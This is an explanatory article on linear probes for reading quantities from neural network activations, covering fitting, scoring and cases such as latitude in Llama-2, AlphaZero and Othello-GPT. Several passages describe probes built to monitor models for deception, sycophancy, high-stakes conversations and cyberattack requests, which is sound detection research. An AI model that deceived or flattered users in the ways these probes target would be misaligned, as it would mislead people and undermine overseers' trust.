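# Linear probes: testing whether a neural network represents a named quantity, and in what form

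## What is a linear probe, and what can it tell us?

A linear probe is a small statistical model that predicts some property of an input from the numbers a neural network computes while processing that input. For example, a probe might predict how far north a city lies from the numbers the network computes while processing the city's name. Researchers train the probe after the network has been trained, without changing the network. If the probe predicts well on examples outside its training data, the network's internal numbers, called activations, contain information about the property in a form that a weighted sum can extract. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a burst of such work between 2016 and 2019 that found many kinds of information in activations. They warn that researchers still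 need to consider carefully what they can conclude from the presence of information.

### Layers, activations and directions

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights that were set in training and are the same for every input, and passes on a new list. This new list, which depends on the input, is called an activation. It is a vector, a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list.

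Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a starting vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector, as the layers update it, the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in, so at any depth the stream is the starting vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. Attention layers also move information from one token's stream to another's, so the vector at the last token of "St. Peter's Basilica" can reflect the whole name. Each token's vector has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

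Single entries of the residual stream have no special standing. As Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights that interact with it to match, and get a model that behaves identically. So there is little reason to expect latitude to sit in entry number 812. A more natural place to look is a direction, a fixed vector **w** along which one can measure any activation **h** by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up:

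w · h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d

Suppose that activations had only three entries, and that the direction **w** = (10, 0, 5) plus a constant of 5 gave latitude. A city with the activation (4, 7, 1) would come out at 40 + 0 + 5 + 5 = 50, or 50 degrees north. A city with (−3, 7, −2) would come out at −30 + 0 − 10 + 5 = −35, or 35 degrees south. Latitude depends only on the first and third entries, so the middle one is free to represent something else. Adding a tenth of **w** to the first city's activation raises its latitude reading by 12.5 degrees, but the arithmetic doesn't show whether the network would then treat the city as lying further north.

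### From a named quantity to a probe

A probe's target is a named quantity, meaning a property that people can define and label without looking inside the network. Some named quantities are categories. The standard example is part of speech, since a linguist can mark each word in a text as a noun, a verb and so on. Others are continuous, like latitude, which anyone can look up in an atlas. The labels have to come from outside the network because otherwise there would be no independent way to check the probe's predictions.

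Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, sets it out formally. The original network *f* maps an input *x* to an output *y*, and on the way it computes an activation *f_l(x)* at layer *l*. The probe *g* maps that activation to a prediction of the named quantity *z*. The quantity need not be anything the network was built to produce. In Belinkov's example, *f* judges the sentiment of a text, while *g* tries to predict parts of speech from *f*'s activations. A linear probe is one in which *g* has the form

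g(h) = Wh + b

where training sets the weights *W* and the constant *b* from labelled examples. For latitude, *W* is a single direction. For part of speech it has one direction per category, and the category with the highest score wins.

This training changes only *W* and *b*, and the network stays frozen. If the network's own weights could also change, training would push them towards making parts of speech easy to read, and a high score would then describe the altered network rather than the original. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares probes to thermometers placed at many points in the model. Like a thermometer, a probe is not much use if it changes what it measures.

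### What the early studies set out to measure

Several researchers had the idea at about the same time. Belinkov traces it to two 2015 papers that trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Researchers did this, then and in later work, because they could see that the vectors helped with translation or sentiment analysis but had little idea what information they contained.

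Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, trained classifiers to recover a sentence's length, words and word order from a vector representing the whole sentence. They reasoned that if no classifier can predict a property from a vector, then the vector does not encode the property, or at least not in a useful way. The converse is less certain, as one of their results shows. They made some of the sentence vectors by averaging word vectors, which does not explicitly record the number of words. Yet a classifier could sort these averages into eight length bands with 45% to 65% accuracy, compared with about 20% for always guessing the most common band. This was mainly a by-product of averaging. Word vectors scatter around zero, so the average for a long sentence tends to lie closer to zero than the average for a short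 one.

In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) trained small networks to work out bracketed sums one symbol at a time, and asked which method the best network had found. Take 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7). After reading the 3, someone who solves the brackets separately has −1, while someone who keeps a running total has 5 − 2 + 3 = 6. They trained linear "diagnostic classifiers" to predict each of these intermediate values from the network's hidden state. They kept the classifiers linear so that the classifiers would only read information out and not do the sums themselves. Across 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, the predictions correlated at 0.95 with the running total and at 0.52 with the bracket-by-bracket values.

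Testing two rival hypotheses on the same hidden states is much more informative than reporting a single high score. But Hupkes and colleagues also held that accurate prediction indicates that the network computes the information, and they concluded that it follows something close to the running-total strategy. That conclusion is about how the network gets its answer, and they didn't test it by altering the hidden state to see whether the answer changed. Belinkov remarks that early work largely took this inference from accurate prediction to the network's computation for granted.

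Alain and Bengio had the narrower aim of measuring linear separability, which is how well flat boundaries in activation space can divide one class from another at a given depth. They attached linear classifiers to successive layers of image-classification networks and trained each one to predict the same classes as the network itself. In ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, the probe's error was 0.99 at the input, 0.94 after the first block of layers and 0.31 after the sixteenth and last block, falling at almost every block in between.

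Part of that fall in error may come from probes at later blocks having more inputs, which makes classification easier. To keep the probes small, Alain and Bengio averaged each channel of an activation over the whole image, which left 256 inputs at the early blocks and 2,048 at the final ones. But the number of inputs doesn't explain the whole fall, because the error also dropped from 0.77 to 0.51 across six consecutive blocks that all have 1,024 channels.

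On its face the result is puzzling. A layer sees the photograph only through the layers before it, so it cannot add information about what the photograph shows. The formal statement is the data-processing inequality. If *Z* depends on *X* only by way of *Y*, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where *I*, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. Information about the class can only stay level or shrink with depth, and yet the probes do better and better. Alain and Bengio explain this with a picture of a lion next to the raw bytes of an image file. The bytes contain at least as much information, but only the picture would let a person run in time. Layers make information easier to use, and a linear probe measures how far they have got by one fixed standard of ease.

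### Decodable, represented, used

People can easily confuse three claims when interpreting probing results. The first is that a quantity is decodable, meaning that a probe of a stated kind can predict it from activations on held-out data. The second is that the network represents the quantity in a given form, for example as a direction. The third is that the network uses that representation to produce its output. Latitude is a convenient example for distinguishing these claims.

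Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of 39,585 places through Llama-2, a family of language models, and saved the residual stream at the last token of each name. They trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from these activations. At 60% of the largest model's depth, the probe reached an R² of 0.911 on places held out of training, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. *More than Correlation* (2023) describes similar linear maps that decode coordinates from the activations of two other language models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo.

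On its own, this could be close to trivial. The name of a well-known place determines its latitude, so a sufficiently powerful decoder with a built-in atlas could get the answer from the text alone, without a language model. By the data-processing inequality, the activations cannot contain more information about the latitude than the text does. But the network may look up the latitude, so that a weighted sum of the activations at layer 50 is enough to recover it, whereas a decoder working from the text would need an atlas.

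Even a linear probe can owe much of its score to surface features of the text. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, counted short runs of letters in place names and trained ordinary predictors on those counts. Spelling alone gave an R² of 0.61 for places around the world, since a name's spelling reveals much about the language it comes from. Garg proposes comparing every probe score with a floor, which is what simple features of the input already predict, and a ceiling, which is what the full input could predict. With the ceiling set at 1, Llama-2's score of 0.911 covers (0.911 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61), or about 77%, of the distance from floor to ceiling, which is a substantial gain over spelling. For places within New York City, the floor is 0.33 and the published scores run from 0.22 to 0.36, so they give no good reason to think that the model has a map of the city.

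Suppose the score is well above the floor. It still does not follow that the network represents latitude. Gurnee and Tegmark raise the difficulty themselves. Imagine a network that has one direction for "is in France", another for "is in Kenya" and so on, all at right angles, and nothing whatever about geography beyond that. Write **u**_c for the direction of country *c*, scaled to length 1, and build a probe from the weighted sum

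w = Σ_c latitude(c) · u_c

For a place in France, only the French term contributes to **w** · **h**, so the result is the latitude of the middle of France. The probe is linear and would score well on a world map, but all its geographic information came from the labels.

Gurnee and Tegmark tried to distinguish this network from one with a real latitude direction by removing one country at a time from the probe's training data and testing the probe on that country. A probe assembled from separate country directions would have learned no weight for the missing country, so it should fail there. Their error for a place is the share of all places whose predicted positions are closer to its true location than its own predicted position is. Random guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, the error was 0.071 with the country in the training data and 0.164 without it. The probes tended to put a missing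 country in the right position relative to the others but in the wrong absolute place. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has learned spatial features of its own, and they concede that membership features for regions that cut across borders could produce the same pattern. Their assessment seems about right, since the result counts against the simplest country-based explanation but doesn't rule out subtler ones.

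*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026), which reviews the idea that networks represent concepts as directions, distinguishes the formation of a representation from its use. Formation concerns the path from the input to the activation, and use concerns the path from the activation to the output. A probe tests only the first path. The network's output plays no part in training or scoring the probe, so even a high score cannot show that the output depends on what the probe found. Testing that requires changing the activation and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

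Lee and colleagues also require a claim about formation to specify the model, the location in the network, the quantity and the data. They then count the quantity as linearly represented if some *W* and *b* predict it from the activation with an average error below a chosen tolerance. This definition makes the claim testable, but it is lenient about form. The imaginary network with only country directions would meet it for latitude if the tolerance were large enough to allow errors like placing Marseille in the middle of France.

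Gurnee and Tegmark did intervene, though their clearest example concerns dates. In the smallest Llama-2 model, they found a neuron, a single unit of the network, whose value correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model prompts stating that a work "was written in 19", so that the next token had to supply the decade, and set the neuron to a range of values. The model's prediction shifted for all three works they tried, a song, a film and a book. This is decent evidence that the model uses that neuron when it dates a work, but it isn't evidence that the model uses the direction the latitude probe found.

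Decodability also doesn't guarantee that the model uses the information. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports tests of both on the same models, for the relation between a concept and its parent category. The relation was linearly decodable in all four models. In two Llama models, the directions the method found also had a fairly strong influence on which words the model predicted. In Qwen3 14B, decoding accuracy was often reasonable, but the directions had only a weak influence on the model's predictions.

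## How is a probe trained and scored?

Fitting a linear probe is ordinary statistics, and most of the difficulty is in the surrounding decisions. Researchers choose a quantity, label examples of it, run the examples through the network and save the activations at a chosen layer and token. They fit the probe on part of the data, test it on the rest, and usually repeat this for every layer. Belinkov writes the score as a function of the probe, the labelled examples, the network and the network's training data. Changing any of these can change the score, so two published scores are rarely directly comparable.

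### Labels and activations

Latitude labels are easy to get. Gurnee and Tegmark took place names and coordinates from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, and kept only places whose articles had at least 5,000 page views over three years. At each layer, the activations at the last token of each name form a table with one row per place and one column per entry of the residual stream. For the largest Llama-2 model, the table has 8,192 columns.

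Behaviour is harder to label. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained a probe to recognise conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences. They had another language model, GPT-4o, write the training examples and rate the stakes from 1 to 10, then discarded those rated 4 to 7. They also removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier could sort by words like "trivial". They filtered ambiguous cases out of the test data too, so their scores measure the probe's performance on fairly clear cases.

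The tokens from which activations are taken can reveal the label. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained deception probes on pairs of conversations. In each pair, one conversation opens with an instruction to be honest and the other with an instruction to be deceptive, and both continue with the same unfinished fact, such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". They took activations only from the unfinished fact, because a probe trained on the instruction could distinguish the conversations by the word "deceptive" alone.

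### Fitting the weights

When the quantity has two classes, the usual choice is logistic regression. The probe turns its weighted sum into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A sum of 0 gives a probability of one half, and the probe predicts the first class whenever the sum is above 0. Training looks for the **w** and b that minimise

−(1/N) Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + α‖w‖²

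where yᵢ is 1 or 0 depending on the class of example i. This is the version in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026). The first part is large when the probe is confidently wrong. The second part is a regularisation penalty, the sum of the squared weights times a strength α that the researcher sets. Without the penalty, training has no natural stopping point if some direction separates the classes perfectly, since doubling **w** then always lowers the loss.

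Papers define the penalty differently, so a published penalty strength is hard to interpret without its formula. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), which probes for the larger of two numbers, uses ‖w‖²/(2γ), where a larger γ means a weaker penalty.

Continuous quantities like latitude call for ridge regression, which minimises squared error plus the same kind of penalty. If *A* is the table of activations and *Y* the column of true values, the weights that minimise ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖² are

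W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹ AᵀY

where *I* is the identity matrix. There is no need for step-by-step training, because the formula gives the answer directly. Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary least squares. In practice researchers try a range of strengths. *World Properties without World Models* (2026), which also adds a constant to the formula, tries twenty values of λ from 0.01 to 1,000, and a wider range for transformer activations.

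The difference-of-means probe, or mass-mean probe, is simpler still. It averages the activations in each class and subtracts:

w = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Marks and Tegmark (2023) argue in *The Geometry of Truth* for using the difference of means, because logistic regression can find a good boundary without finding the direction a network uses for a concept. Suppose a network has one direction for truth and another for an unrelated feature, and the two are not at right angles. Logistic regression tilts its direction away from the truth direction to cancel the interference from the unrelated feature. The difference of means recovers the truth direction, as long as the unrelated feature has the same average in both classes.

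To predict new data of the same kind, Marks and Tegmark tilt the boundary using linear discriminant analysis, a method from 1936. It replaces the difference in class means, μ⁺ − μ⁻, with Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻), where the covariance matrix Σ measures how activations vary within the classes. Both directions need a threshold. Marks and Tegmark centre the data and cut at zero, while *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) keeps the direction fixed and finds the threshold by logistic regression.

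A non-linear probe puts a layer of hidden units between the activation and the prediction:

g(h) = W₂ ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Gurnee and Tegmark used 256 hidden units. Such a probe can imitate any linear probe, yet it sometimes does worse on held-out data. For the dates of news headlines in the smallest Llama-2 model, the linear probe reached an R² of 0.564 and the non-linear one 0.467. The likely reason is overfitting, meaning that the extra weights had fitted accidents of the training examples.

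### Four activations worked by hand

Suppose activations have two entries and only the first represents the quantity, at ten units per step. A researcher may also sort the four training examples into "low" (10 and 20) and "high" (30 and 40).

| Activation | Quantity | Class | Score along (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 10 | low | 4 |
| (2, 0) | 20 | low | 4 |
| (3, 1) | 30 | high | 7 |
| (4, 3) | 40 | high | 11 |

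Least squares on the quantities gives the direction (10, 0), which puts no weight on the second entry and predicts all four values without error.

The difference of means uses only each example's class, low or high. The low activations average (1.5, 1) and the high ones (3.5, 2), so the direction is (2, 1). The midpoint between the averages, (2.5, 1.5), scores 2 × 2.5 + 1.5 = 6.5, and using that score as the threshold classifies all four examples correctly. A new activation, (2, 6), has a true value of 20, which least squares predicts exactly. The difference of means gives it a score of 2 × 2 + 6 = 10, well above the threshold, and so misclassifies it as high.

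The error comes from the second entry, which happens to average 1 in the low class and 2 in the high class. The covariance correction helps by giving that entry less weight, because it varies four times as much as the first within each class. The corrected direction is (8, 1) and the threshold is 21.5. The new activation scores 22, so the probe still narrowly misclassifies it.

Logistic regression would not have fixed the two-class version. Without a penalty, it approaches the direction that leaves the widest gap between the classes, which for these four points is again (2, 1). Least squares did better because it was fitted to the actual values, 10, 20, 30 and 40. Sorting them into two classes discarded the information that the first entry fully accounts for the quantity.

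### From many tokens to one score

The last token of a place name is an obvious one to probe, but a conversation may have thousands of tokens, any of which could matter. A probe can score each token and then combine, or pool, the scores. The table shows the pooling methods that McKenzie and colleagues compared, each applied to five tokens with scores of −1, −1, −1, 7 and −1. A positive total means "high stakes".

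| Pooling | Score for the whole text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | the last token's score | −1 |
| Mean | average of all the scores | 0.6 |
| Maximum | highest score | 7 |
| Maximum of rolling means | highest average over T neighbouring tokens | 3 (T = 2) |
| Softmax | average weighted by exp(score / φ) | 3.4 (φ = 5) |
| Attention | average weighted by exp(q · h) | depends on q |

In the attention version, training sets a second direction, **q**, alongside **w**, so the probe learns how much weight to give each token as well as how to score it. The probe is no longer strictly linear, because each token's weight depends on the token's activation.

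McKenzie and colleagues found that attention probes did best, narrowly ahead of softmax and mean probes, and that last-token probes did poorly throughout. They point out that whether a situation is high-stakes often depends on the whole conversation. Bajwa and Poesio found the same for high stakes, but last-token probes did best in their tests for sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's false belief. Their sycophantic and candid replies shared a template and differed mostly in the final word, so averaging mixed one informative token with many uninformative ones.

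Long texts make this dilution worse. If the text above had 100 tokens and the other 99 scored −1, its mean would fall from 0.6 to −0.92 and the probe would miss it. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, ran into this problem when looking for requests for help with cyberattacks, and turned to methods based on the maximum. The maximum stays at 7 however long the text is. But a single misjudged token can cause a false alarm, and a long text has more tokens to misjudge.

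### Accuracy, R² and AUROC

Accuracy is the share of examples that the probe puts in the right class. It depends heavily on how common each class is. If 5% of conversations are high-stakes, a probe that labels every conversation "low" is 95% accurate but detects none of the high-stakes ones.

For continuous quantities the standard score is R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for:

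R² = 1 − Σ(z − ẑ)² / Σ(z − z̄)²

Here z is a true value, ẑ the prediction and z̄ the average. For the values 10, 20, 30 and 40, the squared distances from the average add up to 500. A probe that is off by 5 every time has squared errors that add up to 100, so its R² is 0.8. On the values 20 and 30 alone, the same probe is still off by 5 each time, but its R² drops to 0. On held-out data, R² is negative if the predictions are worse than always guessing the average.

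A probe's R² can therefore fall even if the network has not got worse at representing the quantity. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies, and probed them for a measure of the studies' total precision. On a new kind of data, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40. But the best R² achievable from the input also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, because the new data revealed less about that measure.

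AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the probe scores a random example of the positive class above a random example of the negative class. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the four-point example, after adding the activation (2, 6), the low examples have scores of 4, 4 and 10, and the high examples have scores of 7 and 11. The high example scores above the low one in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83, while accuracy is four out of five.

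AUROC needs no threshold because it only compares scores with each other. Bajwa and Poesio chose it because one threshold would not suit both logistic regression, which centres its scores on zero, and a raw difference of means, which does not. AUROC also stays at 0.5 for an uninformative probe whatever the class balance. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used it in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* to compare probes on 113 datasets, in some runs with as few as 5% or as many as 95% positive examples.

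But using a probe requires choosing a threshold, and a good AUROC can hide poor performance at that threshold. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe had an average AUROC above 0.95 on their development data. On the test data, with the threshold set so that only 1% of low-stakes cases raised a false alarm, it caught 43% of the high-stakes cases.

### Keeping training and test data apart

A probe's score is meaningful only on examples that were not used to fit it. Marks and Tegmark, for instance, trained on a random 80% of a dataset and tested on the other 20%. Researchers should choose settings such as the penalty and the layer on separate validation data, because choosing them by test score lets the test data influence the probe. A common alternative is cross-validation. In the five-fold version, the researcher divides the training data into five parts, trains on four, checks on the fifth,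 and repeats this until each part has been used for checking. Any rescaling of the activations should also be based only on the training parts, as in *World Properties without World Models*.

A random split into training and test data can overstate how well a probe generalises. For example, a dataset might contain fifty sentences about Paris, all labelled 48.9 degrees north. If forty are in the training data and ten in the test data, the probe can score well on those ten by recognising Paris, even if it would do badly on a city it wasn't trained on.

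The remedy is to split the data by entity, so that the sentences about Paris are all in the training set or all in the test set. Recent studies also keep related examples together. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), which predicts whether a model's answer is correct, keeps all the examples for one question in the same fold. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) groups its examples by source passage, and in another experiment draws training and test sentences from separate pools. Bajwa and Poesio keep the two members of each honest–deceptive pair together.

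Examples can also resemble each other without sharing an entity, so Gurnee and Tegmark held out one whole type at a time, such as natural landmarks or books. On their error measure, where random guessing gives 0.5, the largest model's error rose from 0.113 to 0.147 for places around the world, and from 0.159 to 0.271 for songs, films and books. The probe still put these works in roughly the right order. Most of its error came from dating the whole unfamiliar type too early or too late.

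### How much data is enough?

The size of the test set limits how precise a probe's score can be. For a probe with a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 4 percentage points with 100 test examples and just under 1 point with 2,000. Kantamneni and colleagues required at least 100 test examples per dataset and had 1,945 on average.

The size of the training set affects which probe looks best. Linear probes have thousands of weights, and with fewer examples than weights they can usually fit any labels, even random ones. McKenzie and colleagues found that mean pooling did best on small training sets, while attention and softmax needed more data to outperform it.

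Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, asked how many examples it takes to tell two probing set-ups apart, such as the same probe on two language models. Their recipe starts with a small pilot study. The researcher halves the difference in accuracy between the two set-ups and puts the result into a formula from learning theory, which limits how far a trained probe can fall short of the best possible one:

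shortfall ≤ √(2 log(2|F| / δ) / n)

Here n is the number of training examples, |F| is the number of different probes the weights could form, and δ is the chance that the limit fails. Solving for n gives a recommended training set size. When the difference in the pilot was 13 percentage points, the recommended size was about 22,000 examples. When it was 3.4 points, the recommended size was about 325,000.

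Zhu and colleagues then simulated how often a significance test would detect each difference, aiming for at least 80% of the time. They compared BERT, a language model, with GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors, on telling past tense from present. 1,024 test sentences were too few to establish that BERT did better, but 4,096 were enough, with 16,384 for training. Detecting a much larger difference, between BERT and a deliberately damaged copy on spotting swapped words, took only 256 test sentences. On that same task, 16,384 test sentences were not enough to distinguish logistic regression from a small non-linear probe. They say that such a comparison "collapses" and that collecting more data for it is pointless.

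These simulations are more useful than the formula. For BERT against GloVe, the formula gave recommended training sizes from 158,000 to 4.6 million, depending on the pilot. It also rests on a miscount. A probe with 769 weights of 32 bits each has 2³² raised to the power of 769 possible settings, but Zhu and colleagues multiply 2³² by 769 and base their published recommendations on the result. With the correct count, a recommendation of 22,000 examples would become about 8 million, far more than their own simulations show to be necessary. Their practical finding still holds that a difference of three or four points between two models can take thousands of test sentences to confirm.

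### Penalty, method, layer and token

A stronger penalty can change the direction a probe finds and make its predictions worse. In the four-point example, ridge regression with λ = 1 moves the direction from (10, 0) to about (9.1, 1.0), and λ = 10 moves it to (6.4, 2.5), because the penalty tends to spread weight over entries that rise and fall together. For the point (2, 6), where the true value is 20, the predictions become 24 and 28.

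Changing the penalty used to train a probe can decide whether a finding appears. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) compared truth probes on base models and on the chat models made from them. In Llama models, the probe directions for sycophantic lying and for other falsehoods were less alike after chat training. The researchers chose a penalty of 10⁻⁴ after trying six values between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁴ on one Llama model. In two pairs of Qwen models, the same effect appeared only when they raised the penalty to 1. They report this, but a team that had tried only one setting could have reached the opposite conclusion about Qwen.

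No fitting method is best in every case. Marks and Tegmark found the difference of means less accurate than logistic regression on the smallest Llama-2 model and about equally accurate on larger ones. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), the two methods performed similarly on most styles of medical text. On clinical notes in telegraphic shorthand, the style furthest from the textbook prose used in training, the difference of means scored higher in all four models, by an average of 0.07 AUROC. A plausible explanation is that logistic regression had fitted the textbook style too closely.

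Scores also vary with layer depth. In Gurnee and Tegmark's work, they rose steadily through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Bajwa and Poesio selected layer 12 of 32 for deception, 19 for sycophancy and 20 for high stakes, though for deception every layer from 11 to 20 was nearly perfect in cross-validation. Choosing the layer with the best test score and reporting that score would overstate the probe's accuracy. With 100 test examples and no signal, accuracy varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points, so the best of 80 independent layers would reach about 62% by chance. Neighbouring layers in a real network are similar, so the effect is smaller, but it remains.

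Probes often work best on activations from the token after the words of interest. Gurnee and Tegmark dated headlines more accurately from an added full stop than from the last word, and Marks and Tegmark also took their activations from the closing punctuation. At the last word, activations sometimes differed mainly by which word it was, so statements ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true. The preceding text also matters. Putting ten random tokens before a name noticeably lowered Gurnee and Tegmark's scores, whereas asking the model for the place's coordinates made almost no difference.

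Comparing token positions can also test the whole procedure. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used pairs such as "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump", which are the same up to the verb. A probe for grammaticality should fail just before the verb, because the error has not appeared yet. They fitted difference-of-means probes to 1,600 sentences at a time, repeated this 100 times with different samples, and required accuracy at least 5 points above that of probes fitted to shuffled labels. Across 25 models, the probes detected grammaticality at the verb and at the final punctuation, but not at the word before the verb.

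## Which quantities have probes found inside networks?

Board games suit probing because a program can compute the correct label for any position. It can also compute which moves would be legal if one square were different, so researchers can edit a network's activations and check whether its predictions change to match.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero program reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. The network takes in the current board and the seven positions before it, passes them through 20 blocks of layers, and outputs an estimate of who will win and a probability for each move. It never trained on human games, so it cannot have picked up human concepts by imitating people.

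McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for chess concepts in AlphaZero's activations. They treated a concept as any function that computes a number from a position. Many of their concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine that adds up scores for features such as mobility, king safety and threats. They wrote another 116 themselves, for features such as forks, pins and pawn structure.

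They took positions from 100,000 human games, removed duplicates, and trained each linear probe on between 50,000 and 100,000 positions. Each block of the network ends in 16,384 activations, so they penalised the sum of the weights' absolute values, which sets most weights to exactly zero. They trained a separate probe for every concept, at every block, and at many points in the network's million-step training run.

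They also ran two controls. In one, they trained the same probe on the network's input to find out what the network adds. In the other, they trained it to predict random numbers. The earliest points in training are a further baseline, because they show what a probe can get from a network of the same shape that has learned almost nothing.

Early in training, probes could barely decode Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position, and their R² began to rise only after 16,000 steps. From step 64,000 onwards, R² exceeded 0.75 for probes applied after ten blocks. Probes also detected whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, and their accuracy rose with depth throughout the network. Since a mate threat depends on a move the opponent has not yet played, McGrath and colleagues infer that the network computes at least one move ahead, before any search. A second training run gave similar results.

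Scores for other concepts, such as threats and the difference in piece counts, peaked early and dropped sharply in the later blocks, so a probe on the last block alone would have missed them. The network may use this information and then discard it, or later blocks may encode it in a way that a linear probe cannot read. Results for a few concepts, like the number of pieces each side has, were uninformative because a probe can read them straight from the input. Several pawn concepts scored close to zero, perhaps because the penalty leaves the probe with too few non-zero weights to cover pawns spread over many squares.

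The probe was trained to reproduce Stockfish's evaluations, but its largest errors reflected what AlphaZero needs to compute. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe's output differed most from Stockfish's. In all 12 extreme cases where the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange of queens. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore a pending capture because its search follows exchanges further before evaluating. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to take the capture into account.

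These results don't show that AlphaZero uses these concepts to choose moves, and McGrath and colleagues say that their probes measure only correlation. They point out that chess concepts are hard to edit one at a time. For instance, moving a queen that is pinned against its king out of danger exposes the king to check. The relationship they found between concepts and the network's output is also a correlation. Early in training, piece counts were the main predictor of the network's estimate of who would win, while king safety and mobility became important later.

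Probes for human concepts can only find what people have already named. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a way to search AlphaZero's activations for new chess concepts without using human labels. The researchers kept the concepts that another AI agent could learn, turned them into puzzles, and tested whether four leading grandmasters could learn them too.

### A board that the network never saw

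AlphaZero receives the board as input, but in *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) tested whether a network would compute the state of the board from a list of moves alone. They used Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's own colour, and the trapped discs change colour. The colour of a disc therefore depends on who placed it and on every flip since.

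Their network, Othello-GPT, is a transformer with 8 layers and 512 activations per token. Each of its 60 tokens stands for a square where a player can move, and nothing in the input indicates which squares are neighbours. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 140,000 games between strong human players.

After training on random games, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. When Li and colleagues removed every training game that began with one particular opening move, about a quarter of all possible games, the error rate was still only 0.02%, so the network had not simply memorised games. The version trained on human games had a higher error rate of 5.17%.

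They then trained a probe for each square to predict whether it was black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20.4%, not much better than the 26.7% they reached on an untrained network. Non-linear probes had error rates as low as 1.7%, compared with 25.4% on an untrained network. An untrained network still passes on some information about the moves, so if the non-linear probe could work out the board from that information by itself, it would have done well there too. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board, and that the representation is non-linear "in an essential way".

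### Why "mine" and "yours" made the difference

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) overturned the second conclusion less than a year later in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They probed the same network, but instead of labelling each disc black or white, they labelled it "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, a linear probe was almost perfect.

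| Method | Labels | Accuracy at first layer (%) | Best accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common state for that square and move number | black, white, empty | – | 61.8 |
| Linear probe | black, white, empty | 62.2 | 75.0 |
| Non-linear probe | black, white, empty | 63.4 | 98.7 |
| Linear probe | mine, yours, empty | 90.9 | 99.6 |

We can see why the labels matter by setting m = 1 for a "mine" disc and m = −1 for a "yours" disc, and t = 1 when Black is about to move and t = −1 when White is.

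| Player to move | Disc | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Black (t = 1) | mine (m = 1) | black |
| Black (t = 1) | yours (m = −1) | white |
| White (t = −1) | mine (m = 1) | white |
| White (t = −1) | yours (m = −1) | black |

A disc is black when t × m is 1 and white when it is −1. Suppose the network has one direction for m and another for t. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the two, am + bt + k. In the two rows where the disc is black, the sums are a + b + k and −a − b + k, which average k. The sums in the two white rows also average k, so no choice of weights can put both black rows above a threshold and both white rows below it. A non-linear probe can, because its hidden units can respond differently on Black's turns and White's turns. A linear probe trained only on Black's turns would also succeed, since "mine" and "black" then mean the same thing.

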